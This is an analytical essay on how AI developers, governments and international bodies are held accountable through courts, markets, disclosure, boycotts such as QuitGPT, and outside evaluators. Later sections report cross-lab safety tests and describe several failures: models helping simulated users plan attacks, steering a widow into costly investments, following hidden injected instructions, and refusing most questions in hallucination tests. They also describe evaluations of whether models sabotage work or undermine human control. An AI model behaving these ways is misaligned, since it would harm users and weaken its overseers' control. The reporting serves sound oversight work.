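A government can largely decide when its citizens may sue it, because the traditional doctrine of sovereign immunity bars suits against a state without its consent. In the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, the US government consented to many negligence claims but excluded those arising from policy judgments, wartime combat, and injuries abroad. If a federal agency's AI system wrongly stopped someone's medical treatment in Ohio, that person might have a claim, unless a judge considered the choice of system a matter of policy. A villager in another country whom a US military system wrongly identified as a fighter would have no claim under the Act.

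Claimants who want a court order rather than money have better prospects. In Anthropic's suit over the Pentagon's demands, for example, a judge struck down three of the government's four measures. But those measures were public, and much of what governments do with AI is secret. In 2013 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance programme, by five votes to four, because the lawyers and activists who brought it could not show that anyone had intercepted their messages. Someone flagged for surveillance by a secret AI system would probably have the same problem.

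Even a claimant who can show harm may be denied the evidence. In 1948 an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians aboard sued for the accident report. The Supreme Court ruled in 1953, without reading the report, that the government could withhold it as a state secret. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and contained little about the equipment. The Dutch court held the government's secrecy about SyRI against the government, whereas the American privilege puts the claimant at a disadvantage.

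Lawmakers have also written exemptions into the new AI laws. The EU's AI Act exempts systems that governments or their contractors use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a police force later uses such a system in ordinary criminal investigations, the Act applies. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024, excludes national defence. It also lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, provided these respect international law. The convention has no court of its own, so claimants would have to go to national courts.

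Uses of AI that are exempt from AI law are still subject to other laws. In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a British national security programme that intercepted communications in bulk had violated the right to private life. People could bring similar complaints if an AI system analyzed the messages. The court can order compensation, but it relies on governments to change their practices, and it has no jurisdiction over the United States or China.

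Grant and Keohane's example of legal accountability is the International Criminal Court (ICC). They describe it as having no participatory element, although victims can present their views at its hearings and receive reparations. The ICC tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, and its statute gives high officials no immunity. It cannot try a state, a company or an AI system. If a general used an AI system to choose targets and knew that it was selecting civilians, the ICC could try the general. If the system malfunctioned and nobody had meant to attack civilians, prosecutors would find it very hard to prove the necessary intent.

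The United States, China and Russia have not joined the International Criminal Court, but the court can still charge their citizens with crimes committed on a member's territory. In 2023 it issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin over the deportation of Ukrainian children. But it depends on states to make arrests, and Putin has avoided most members' territory. The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states, but only with their consent. In 1986 it ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting the Contras and mining Nicaragua's harbours. The United States had withdrawn from the proceedings before the ruling, and it then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

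### Suing an international body

States usually give international organizations immunity so that no single country's judges can control them. Without immunity, a court in the country hosting a joint AI laboratory could order the laboratory to withdraw a model or hand over a copy as evidence, even if every other member objected. But immunity also leaves people harmed by the organization with no court to go to.

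*Jam v. International Finance Corporation* tested how far international bodies are immune from suit in the United States. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to private companies, had lent 450 million dollars for a coal-fired power plant in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 2015 local fishermen and farmers sued it in Washington, saying that the plant had polluted their water and air and that the corporation had failed to enforce the loan's environmental conditions. The lower courts dismissed the case because they considered the corporation's immunity absolute.

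In 2019 the Supreme Court disagreed, by seven votes to one. It held that international organizations have only the same immunity as foreign governments, which does not cover commercial activity with a sufficient connection to the United States. The case went back to the district court, which dismissed it again because the central conduct had taken place in India. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time, so it ended after seven years without a trial.

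The corporation's founding agreement allows some suits. American courts have read it as permitting those that help the corporation do its work, such as claims by lenders and business partners, who might not deal with it if they could not sue. The courts did not extend this to the fishermen, so the people living beside the corporation's project could not hold it legally accountable, though those who chose to do business with it could.

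The United Nations has stronger protection. In October 2010 cholera broke out in Haiti, which had no recorded history of the disease, after sewage from a base of UN peacekeepers reached a river. The outbreak killed about 10,000 people. A 1946 treaty gives the UN immunity in national courts but requires it to provide some other way to settle private claims, and its agreement with Haiti promised a claims commission. The UN never set one up. It rejected the claims of 5,000 victims in 2013, saying they would involve a review of policy, and American courts upheld its immunity in 2015 and 2016.

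In December 2016 UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologized to Haitians and proposed a 400-million-dollar programme, of which states funded only a small fraction. Lawyers and journalists had secured the apology through years of campaigning, not a court judgment.

A joint AI project would have these problems too unless its founders dealt with them in the charter. If it had the UN's immunity, it could release a harmful model and decide for itself which victims to compensate. If it had only the immunity the Supreme Court recognized in *Jam*, Americans harmed by its products could probably sue it in the United States, but people elsewhere might not be able to. The European laboratory planned for 2027 might avoid the problem if its founders register it as an ordinary company with states as shareholders, because it would then normally have no more immunity than any other company in its host country.

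Founders who want immunity for their laboratory could add an independent tribunal for outsiders' claims. This could help persuade courts to accept the immunity, since in 1999 the European Court of Human Rights accepted an international organization's immunity partly because its staff had another way to pursue their complaints. Under the 1972 convention on damage from space objects, an organization that has accepted the convention is liable without proof of fault if its satellite causes damage on Earth. If it does not pay within six months, the injured state can claim from the organization's members. A similar rule would give a laboratory's members a financial reason to supervise it, though individuals would depend on their own government to bring the claim.

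### Whether lawsuits deter

A judgment can compensate someone after a harm, but legal accountability does more good if the prospect of a judgment prevents the harm. Supporters of the liability bills expect that prospect to lead AI companies to prevent harm. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits* quotes Meetali Jain, director of the Tech Justice Law Project, as saying that strong product liability law leads companies to consider safety throughout design and development.

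Economists explain the effect by comparing costs. Suppose a test costs 60 million dollars and reduces the chance of a 10-billion-dollar accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. The test prevents an expected 100 million dollars of harm, so a company that would have to pay for the whole accident has good reason to run it. If victims could prove their case only half the time, the test would save the company 50 million dollars on average, so skipping it would be cheaper.

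Companies' conduct so far fits this reasoning but does not prove it. In November 2025, a year after Garcia sued, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. By then it also faced criticism from senators, regulators and the press, so the lawsuits were probably only one cause. Lawsuits can also lead to large payments. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay at least 1.5 billion dollars, about 3,000 dollars a book, to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The claimants had a strong position because US copyright law sets damages for each work without requiring proof of loss. Nobody has set comparable damages for break-ins by AI agents or bad advice from chatbots.

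Judgments often come late. Australia automated its Robodebt scheme in 2016, but the government did not concede in court until November 2019 that a debt it had calculated by the scheme's method was unlawful. Compensation can also be too small, especially for victims abroad. A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. A US judge sent the claims to Indian courts, and the company settled for 470 million dollars, about a seventh of what India had demanded.

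The threat of damages deters very large accidents less well, because a company cannot pay more than it has. It loses the same amount whether an accident costs ten times its value or a thousand times, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the worse one. One remedy is to make companies pay for risks before a disaster happens. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages in smaller cases where the company's conduct could easily have led to a catastrophe.

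Keith's panel discussed compulsory insurance modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 US law that requires nuclear operators to carry insurance and limits what they owe after an accident. An insurer would want to inspect a developer's safeguards before selling it a policy. But insurers have little experience to draw on in pricing the risk of an AI catastrophe, and the limit on liability would leave victims or taxpayers to bear the worst losses.

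Courts can also act before harm occurs, if a statute lets them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* describes a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026. Under the bill, the federal government would need a judge's approval to block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than a billion dollars in damage. This power would avoid the delay of a damages claim, but the government would have to convince a judge that the danger was imminent, relying mostly on evidence from the company that built the model.

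## Market accountability: investors and customers

Unlike courts, customers and investors can make an AI company lose money even if it has broken no law. Grant and Keohane call this market accountability, and stress that companies owe it to investors and consumers, not to an abstract force called "the market". Customers can stop buying. Shareholders can sell, which lowers the share price and makes it more expensive for the company to raise money. Lenders can refuse a loan or charge more interest. They all judge the company by whatever they care about, whether that is price, politics or the treatment of workers.

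Customers hold a firm accountable when they leave because they object to its conduct, as when someone cancels ChatGPT because they think OpenAI is helping the government spy on citizens. Someone who cancels because a rival is cheaper has not made that kind of judgment. Keohane (2006), in *Keohane Memo for Workshop Accountability in World Politics 2006*, replied to a critic who would reserve the word "accountability" for highly institutionalized relationships in which the accountability holder has specific entitlements. That definition would exclude market accountability. Keohane was generally sympathetic to the critic's view, though he and Grant had used a looser definition.

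### The case for markets

In April 2023 a US government agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, asked the public how to make AI accountable. In *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, Chilson and Rinehart replied that markets had held software to account for decades and would do the same for AI. Both were research fellows at the Center for Growth and Opportunity, which favours light regulation.

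Those who favour market accountability argue that a company that disappoints its customers loses them to a rival, and that other customers learn of its failings from reviews and ratings. Customers who care how a company handles their data can favour one that publishes its practices. Companies may also pay for audits and certificates to win customers' trust, and can adapt these as customers' demands change. Compulsory audits could work less well, because companies would spend money on satisfying the regulator instead of on the product. Small rivals might not be able to afford the audits, which would leave large companies with less competition.

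Chilson and Rinehart concede that markets can fail in two relevant ways. A company usually knows more about its product than its customers do, and a product can harm third parties whose losses its users never notice. They treat both as exceptions, and argue that a government should show that such a failure exists before it intervenes. They add that entrepreneurs can often profit by fixing these failures, as new businesses that certify AI systems are trying to do.

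The exception for third parties is large in the case of AI. If someone else's AI agent breaks into a hospital's computer systems, the hospital may never have bought anything from the agent's developer. And if Grant and Keohane are right about stockholders, the developer's stockholders would seldom object on the hospital's behalf.

Grant and Keohane are more hopeful about consumers, and cite the campaign against Nike. In 1998 Nike's chairman, Phil Knight, admitted that its products had become synonymous with slave wages. He promised to raise the minimum age of workers and let outside monitors into the factories. American shoppers had helped punish Nike for its treatment of people in Asia, although the Asian financial crisis was also hurting its sales.

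### QuitGPT

Young American activists started QuitGPT, a campaign to cancel ChatGPT subscriptions, in late January 2026. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation* reports that they objected to political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. He and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a fund supporting Trump. By mid-February more than 17,000 people had signed up. A software developer in Singapore who cancelled had become frustrated with the chatbot's coding before he heard about the donation.

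The campaign grew much larger on 27 February, when the Defense Department broke with Anthropic and, within hours, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon contract. That contract had limits similar to those Anthropic had wanted, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), but many users left anyway. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) cites estimates by the analytics firm Sensor Tower that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT's app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. Downloads of ChatGPT fell 13 percent that day and another 5 percent the next, while downloads of Anthropic's Claude jumped.

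By early March QuitGPT claimed that more than 2.5 million people had taken part in the boycott of ChatGPT. According to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026), that figure included people who had only pledged to stop using ChatGPT or had shared news of the boycott online. OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users.

Even if all 2.5 million people QuitGPT counted in the boycott had cancelled a standard subscription at 20 dollars a month, OpenAI would have lost 600 million dollars a year. That is about 2.4 percent of its annualized revenue, which EMARKETER's *OpenAI turmoil raises reputational stakes for brands* put at more than 25 billion dollars in February.

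The boycott's effect on ChatGPT is hard to see in monthly figures from the analytics firm Apptopia, which give each app's share of the people in the United States who use a leading chatbot app on a given day.

| Month in 2026 | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| January | 45.3% | 1.5% |
| February | about 42% | about 4% |
| March | 38.7% | 10% |
| April | 38.1% | 13.1% |

ChatGPT's share fell by about three points in March, the month after the Pentagon contract, but it had fallen by about as much in February. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) shows the share declining from 57 percent in August 2025, with most of the loss going to Google's Gemini. Fortune (2026) reported that visits to ChatGPT's website fell by 5.6 percent in December 2025, while visits to Gemini's rose by 28 percent. The decline began before the boycott, though the boycott may have prolonged it.

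Claude gained far more than ChatGPT visibly lost. Its daily users in the United States rose by 167 percent in March, according to Apptopia. Many of the new users seem to have kept using ChatGPT as well. In a June brief, Apptopia reported that 58 percent of Claude's users also used ChatGPT in January and that this share then grew, and it concluded that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's mobile users. Epoch AI, a research organization, surveyed American adults and found that weekly use of Claude rose from 3.0 percent in early March to 4.4 percent in mid-March and stayed near that level in April. It warns that the survey cannot tie the rise to any one event.

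OpenAI recovered some of what it had lost. Total ChatGPT downloads were 8 percent higher in March than in February, and The American Bazaar, citing Sensor Tower, later reported that ChatGPT had more than 1.1 billion monthly users worldwide. According to Apptopia's June brief, its American app still had 12 percent fewer daily users than at the start of the year. TechRadar (2026) reported that Claude's share of the web traffic that chatbots send to other sites more than doubled in March, then slipped from 2.91 to 2.66 percent in April. These are aggregate figures, so they don't show how many boycotters came back.

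The boycott may have affected OpenAI's conduct more than its income. By 3 March Altman was renegotiating the contract to add an explicit ban on using OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). He also faced pressure from inside the company, where the head of robotics resigned over the way the deal had been announced. The proposed ban would protect American citizens, who make up most of the campaign's natural supporters, but not people whom the US military watches abroad.

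Customers reacted more strongly to product quality. Microsoft's Copilot app, which QuitGPT did not target, lost 84 percent of its American daily users between March and July 2026, according to Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 after Anthropic gained ground in coding and among businesses. Both cases support Chilson and Rinehart's claim that competition makes AI companies answer to customers for the product itself.

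### Which harms reach investors

US law requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to disclose their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. A company can be liable for misstating them. Its filings therefore record the harms it thinks investors care about.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared these filings with recorded AI incidents. It used 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies involved in at least one incident. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, sorted the incidents and the relevant passages of the filings into the same 24 types of risk. On samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages, its labels agreed closely with a human coder's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 and 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement).

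Allmendinger and colleagues looked at 1,901 incidents in which a company involved had filed reports both before and after. They checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident and whether it did so in its next report. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about that type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent, and Alphabet disclosed no matching risk before or afterwards.

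| Incidents | Number | Type of risk not disclosed before or after |
|---|---|---|
| All matched incidents | 1,901 | 50% |
| System failures, such as errors and security flaws | 796 | 33% |
| Discrimination and toxic content affecting groups or society, before 2024 | 141 | 85% |
| The same, from 2024 | 62 | 3% |
| Disinformation and surveillance, damage to the supply of information, and concentration of power | 169 | 98% |

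Companies have disclosed more since ChatGPT appeared. The undisclosed share of all incidents fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026, but harms in the last row stayed almost entirely undisclosed. Companies had disclosed only 1 percent of the harms in that row beforehand, compared with 29 percent when the researchers shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents, so chance does not explain the low rate. Companies also rarely revised a warning after an incident. Only 1 percent of incidents led to a change that referred specifically to the incident.

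The study probably overstates the gap for disinformation, because it counts only passages that mention AI and so would miss a general warning about misinformation on a company's platform. But it is lenient towards the companies in counting even a vague sentence about the right type of risk as a match. Its incidents come mostly from news coverage, which favours large English-speaking companies. The researchers also could not observe what each incident cost, so a missing warning might mean that the incident cost the company little or that the company hid a large cost.

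They favour the first explanation, and the pattern supports it. People who suffer discrimination or a breach of privacy can complain, sue or leave, but a slightly worse supply of news harms everyone a little and gives nobody a claim. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Grant and Keohane's objection therefore needs qualifying, because shareholders have reason to care about harm to outsiders once a court, a regulator or a large group of customers makes the company pay for it.

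Even this accountability to investors is weaker for companies with high revenue, although they have more to lose. Alphabet's revenue exceeded 400 billion dollars in 2025, so a reasonable investor could ignore a mistake that cost it 100 million. The same loss might ruin a small developer.

### Votes, and what a listing adds

Shareholders who dislike what a company does can sell their shares or vote against its managers. At Meta, voting has little effect because Mark Zuckerberg owns shares with ten votes each and controls about 60 percent of the total vote. In 2019, about two thirds of the votes cast by outside investors favoured replacing him as chairman, but the proposal failed. Alphabet's two founders together hold just over half of its votes.

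Microsoft, Amazon and Apple give every share one vote, so their investors could outvote management. Investors did this at ExxonMobil in 2021, when a small fund called Engine No. 1 persuaded large shareholders to elect three of its candidates to the board. The campaign was partly about climate change, but the fund argued that the company's strategy would lose money. Investors' requests on AI have been smaller and have still failed. At Apple's 2024 annual meeting, about 37 percent of the votes supported a trade union federation's request for a report on how the company used AI.

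The incident study allows a rough test of whether investors' votes make companies more open about harm. Alphabet and Meta, which their founders control, had already disclosed the type of risk in 44 and 41 percent of their incidents. Apple and Amazon, where investors have real voting power, had done so in 17 percent of 72 incidents and 5 percent of 150. These businesses differ too much for a firm conclusion, but the figures show no sign that investors with real voting power demanded more disclosure of harm to outsiders.

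Founder control can help outsiders, because a founder can give up profits without fear of being dismissed. Anthropic's co-founders could refuse the Pentagon's terms knowing that shareholders would find it hard to remove them. But a founder can also take risks that investors would have stopped, and then outsiders have to rely on the founder's judgement.

Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 left its co-founders in control of most shareholder votes, so new investors can sell their shares in protest but have little hope of changing the company's leaders. OpenAI's investors would be in a similar position after a listing if its Foundation kept the right to appoint and remove every director. The Next Web reported that Altman wanted to list OpenAI in the last quarter of 2026, while its finance chief, Sarah Friar, thought the company was not organizationally ready and preferred 2027. In June,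 Caswell (2026) reported in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* that QuitGPT was still urging people to delete the chatbot.

A listing adds more through disclosure, because a listed company must publish audited accounts and quarterly reports, describe its material risks and report certain important events within days. This matters for these two companies, which the study had to leave out because they were private, although OpenAI alone had more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. Investors can also sue over misleading statements. If OpenAI exaggerated its safety precautions and its share price fell when the truth came out, shareholders could recover their losses, but the people harmed by the unsafe system would get nothing from that suit.

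The disclosure rules also have a gap for AI agents. Since December 2023, listed companies have had to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material. The rule covers incidents that endanger the company's own systems or the information on them. If a developer's agents broke into another organization's systems and left the developer's own unharmed, the developer would probably not have to report the break-in under this rule.

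### Lenders to governments and international bodies

Governments are accountable to investors when they borrow. Lenders can refuse to buy a government's bonds or demand higher interest, which is a severe sanction against a state that has to refinance foreign debt. In 1985, as South Africa's government used emergency powers against anti-apartheid protests, the American bank Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its loans to the country. Other banks followed, and within weeks South Africa suspended most repayments of its foreign debt. Chase acted because it thought lending there had become too risky, although campaigners had been urging banks to leave for years.

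Grant and Keohane's claim that large and powerful states do not depend on markets is too strong as a general rule. In September 2022 the British prime minister, Liz Truss, announced large tax cuts without explaining how she would pay for them. Investors sold government bonds so fast that the Bank of England had to intervene, and Truss announced her resignation within a month. In April 2025 Trump paused most of his new tariffs after a sharp fall in US government bonds, and said he had been watching the bond market.

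In both cases investors feared losing money. An abusive AI system rarely threatens a government's ability to repay its debts. Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed hundreds of thousands of people, but refunds and compensation were tiny compared with the national budget, so bondholders had no reason to sell. Investors might even accept lower interest rates from a government with a reckless AI project if they expected it to speed up economic growth. An indebted state that used AI against protesters would be more exposed to investor pressure, but only if lenders expected unrest or foreign sanctions.

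An international body answers to investors only if it borrows, and to customers only if it sells goods or services. The World Bank raises most of its money for lending to middle-income countries by selling bonds. In 2000, opponents of its policies started a boycott of these bonds, and several American cities, including San Francisco, promised not to buy them. The Bank could still borrow at low interest rates, because its member states had pledged capital to cover its debts and most investors cared only about repayment. If member states guaranteed the debts of a joint AI laboratory, its lenders would likewise have little reason to ask what it was building.

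If a laboratory sold access to its models, its customers could punish it only by switching to a competitor, which a monopoly would prevent. Intelsat, which Forethought uses as a precedent, had little competition on international routes until the United States allowed private rivals in the 1980s.

### Harms that buyers and investors have reason to punish

Customers have the clearest reason to punish a company when it harms them, if they notice the harm. A company that buys a model to write software soon finds out if the software fails. It cannot easily find out whether the developer secured the model against theft or tested it for dangerous abilities, and a failure in either might never affect the buyer's work. To punish a company for harming other people, customers need a visible wrong, a well-known brand and a tolerable alternative. QuitGPT had all of these, while the Turkish news outlets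 had a complaint about Google that few people outside Turkey would have heard of.

A boycott also does little to stop a practice that all developers share. Apptopia found that almost none of the heaviest users of AI apps stop using them from one month to the next, so customers who leave one company mostly go to another. If all the leading developers tested their agents behind equally weak barriers, a customer who switched from ChatGPT to Claude would reward another company for the same conduct.

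Some investors have wider interests than Grant and Keohane allow for. An index fund owns shares in nearly every large company, so it may hold an AI developer along with the banks and hospital chains that the developer's agents could damage. In principle it should object to harm that other shareholders would tolerate, but the biggest funds seldom vote against managers on such questions. BlackRock, the largest asset manager, supported about 4 percent of environmental and social proposals in the year to June 2024. Funds also own no shares in public schools or elections, so their shareholdings don't give them the same reason to object to harm there.

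Governments could give buyers and investors more reason to care about AI's risks. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman argue that insurers cannot price these risks until the law is clear about who is liable for harm. They propose that governments decide which outcomes developers must achieve, such as protecting children or preventing help with biological weapons, and license private organizations to verify them. A verified developer might then pay less for insurance, and under a bill in Ohio a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise. Freedman runs Fathom, the organization promoting this model, which would depend heavily on verifiers staying independent of the developers who pay them. But corporate customers and insurers would have a financial reason to ask for verification, whether or not they cared about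 the people it protects.

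## Peer and public reputational accountability

Grant and Keohane describe two mechanisms by which a company can lose the respect of other organizations or the public, even if it keeps its customers and wins its lawsuits. In peer accountability, organizations evaluate their counterparts. Campaign groups, for example, notice whether another group provides accurate information and is easy to work with, and they are reluctant to help a group that does badly. In public reputational accountability, peers and the general public judge an organization, which may lose prestige and self-esteem without any further consequence.

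Investors, courts and supervisors also consider reputation, so it plays some part in every mechanism. Grant and Keohane keep a separate category mainly for cases where the other mechanisms are missing and a bad reputation is the only penalty available.

The Brent Spar dispute involved both mechanisms. In June 1995 Greenpeace's campaign forced Shell to abandon its plan to sink the rig. Greenpeace admitted only in September that it had greatly overestimated the oil on board, after the public had already punished Shell partly because of that estimate. A certification body's report then put Greenpeace's own standing at risk, because other NGOs, journalists and donors ignore a group that raises too many false alarms. Many campaigners, though, objected to dumping rigs at sea whatever they contained, and European governments largely banned the practice in 1998.

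Grant and Keohane call the certification body's verdict a good example of peer accountability, although the body was neither a campaign group nor an oil company and so was not a peer of Greenpeace in the ordinary sense. Their category therefore includes expert evaluators who judge an organization without doing the same work.

Grant and Keohane's example of public reputation is the United States, whose readiness to act alone reduced its "soft power", the ability to shape what others want. It lost reputation in Germany, where the share of people with a favourable view of the United States fell from about 60 percent in 2002 to 45 percent in 2003, after the invasion of Iraq, according to Pew surveys. Peers can also impose penalties, as India did that July when it refused an American request for about 17,000 soldiers to help occupy Iraq, because the UN had not authorized the mission.

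### Two competitors test each other

OpenAI and Anthropic, which are peers in the strict sense, each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's public models in June and early July 2025. Both published their results on 27 August. Each company relaxed some of its models' usual filters so that the tests could show what harmful things the models would try to do in difficult simulated situations.

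*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. An agent built on Claude played users in thousands of long conversations with four OpenAI models. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users plan terrorist attacks, make bombs or develop spyware, and a direct request was usually enough. GPT-4.1 also recommended risky investments to a simulated 68-year-old widow who had said she worried about volatility, and these would have roughly tripled her fees. But OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, did as well as Anthropic's own models or better.

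OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models refused as many as 70 percent of the questions in its hallucination tests and were still often wrong when they answered. Claude was easier to jailbreak than o3 but slightly better at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them.

Competitors have an obvious reason to look for faults in each other's models, but also a reason to be gentle when each is about to publish a report on the other's. Anthropic and OpenAI exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. Anthropic's praise for OpenAI's o3 is probably the most credible finding, because it went against Anthropic's commercial interest. The tests were limited, however, because Anthropic could not read the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. Both companies also examined only models already on sale, so neither could have delayed a release.

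The results had very few consequences. OpenAI replied that Anthropic's findings broadly matched its existing research priorities, and that GPT-5, released earlier in August, already resisted misuse better and flattered users less. It wrote that AI labs should "continue to hold each other accountable", but neither company had said what it would do if the other's models failed.

Anthropic withdrew cooperation from OpenAI that summer for a commercial reason. At the start of August it cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, except for safety testing, because OpenAI's staff had used Anthropic's coding tools in breach of its terms. Losing a competitor's help does not hurt an AI developer very much. Campaign groups often need one another to run a campaign, but Anthropic does not supply the chips, money or researchers that OpenAI needs.

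### Evaluators inside the company

Outside experts can examine a developer more closely than a competitor can, because they are not selling a model of their own. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, was doing some of this work before the pledges of September 2026. Early that year, Anthropic gave it the unredacted version of a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument and redactions. METR says its reviewers considered how much Anthropic had removed from the public version and whether they agreed with its stated reasons.

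On 12 September Amodei promised to give evaluators permanent access to Anthropic like that of employees, and Altman committed OpenAI to doing the same. A month later, Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything, because some information was commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Evaluators would see that information and publish their conclusions about it.

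Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools much like its own risk assessors have. They can publish without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified.

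OpenAI announced its evaluators on 16 November. They work under tighter conditions, as the table shows.

| Evaluator | Company | Task | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Its own assessments, without approval, apart from narrow categories of information |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Narrow reviews of biological risk | Results that Anthropic gives it permission to publish |
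| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Find out, over four months, whether models try to undermine human control | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests for six weeks | Independent findings for the company and the public |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

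METR will also look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. It will set its own priorities within that run.

OpenAI's conditions matter most for Apollo Research. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and that it chooses which employees Apollo's staff may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI has agreed not to hide anything merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. Terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) allow Apollo to say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. In *A Pilot Towards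 Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls its right to explain such limits essential.

Critics argued that this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She thought only two of the four could talk to employees, who can tell an evaluator what it has missed. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz considers all four good choices, but noticed that OpenAI said the scheme met its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

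Money can also compromise an evaluator. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it for the work. The two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not do other significant business with the companies they assess. METR is in a stronger position. It announced on its website in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around 71 million dollars in six months.

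The evaluators METR and Apollo resemble the certification body in the Brent Spar case, because each has a reputation among researchers that it would damage by vouching for a careless company. Either could punish a developer by leaving and explaining why. The developer would lose a credible evaluator, but the evaluator would lose its access, and the developer might replace it with a friendlier firm. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. In June, Amodei wrote that transparency was no longer enough and, according to The Decoder, called for compulsory third-party testing and a government agency able to block dangerous models.

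### Government institutes as testers

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Japan, Singapore, Canada and several other countries have similar bodies. None of them is a peer of the companies whose models it tests. The British institute can examine unreleased systems only if developers agree, because it is not a regulator and no law lets it demand a model.

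That dependence affects what an institute publishes. In its first results, in May 2024, the British institute identified the five models it had tested only by colours, so nobody could hold a poor score against a particular developer. It named the models in later results, including those of a joint British and American test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024. An institute also has good reason to withhold details that would help someone misuse a model, and outsiders then have to trust its summary.

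If anyone can download a model, an institute can test it without the developer's permission. In September 2025 CAISI published a harsh evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. The finding may well be right, but DeepSeek's supporters in China can easily dismiss it because it comes from a rival government that wants American models to win.

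The AI institutes are peers. In 2024 several of them jointly tested a Meta model and learned that small differences in method could change the results. Such cooperation improves their work, but Grant and Keohane doubted that networks of officials would hold anyone to account. The officials can demand information from each other and penalize a member that misbehaves, but the public is not involved and has no standard to apply. Members with similar interests may also collude against outsiders. The institutes test companies' models, but none inspects the military or intelligence systems of another member's government.

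### Grades, a staff letter and a UN panel

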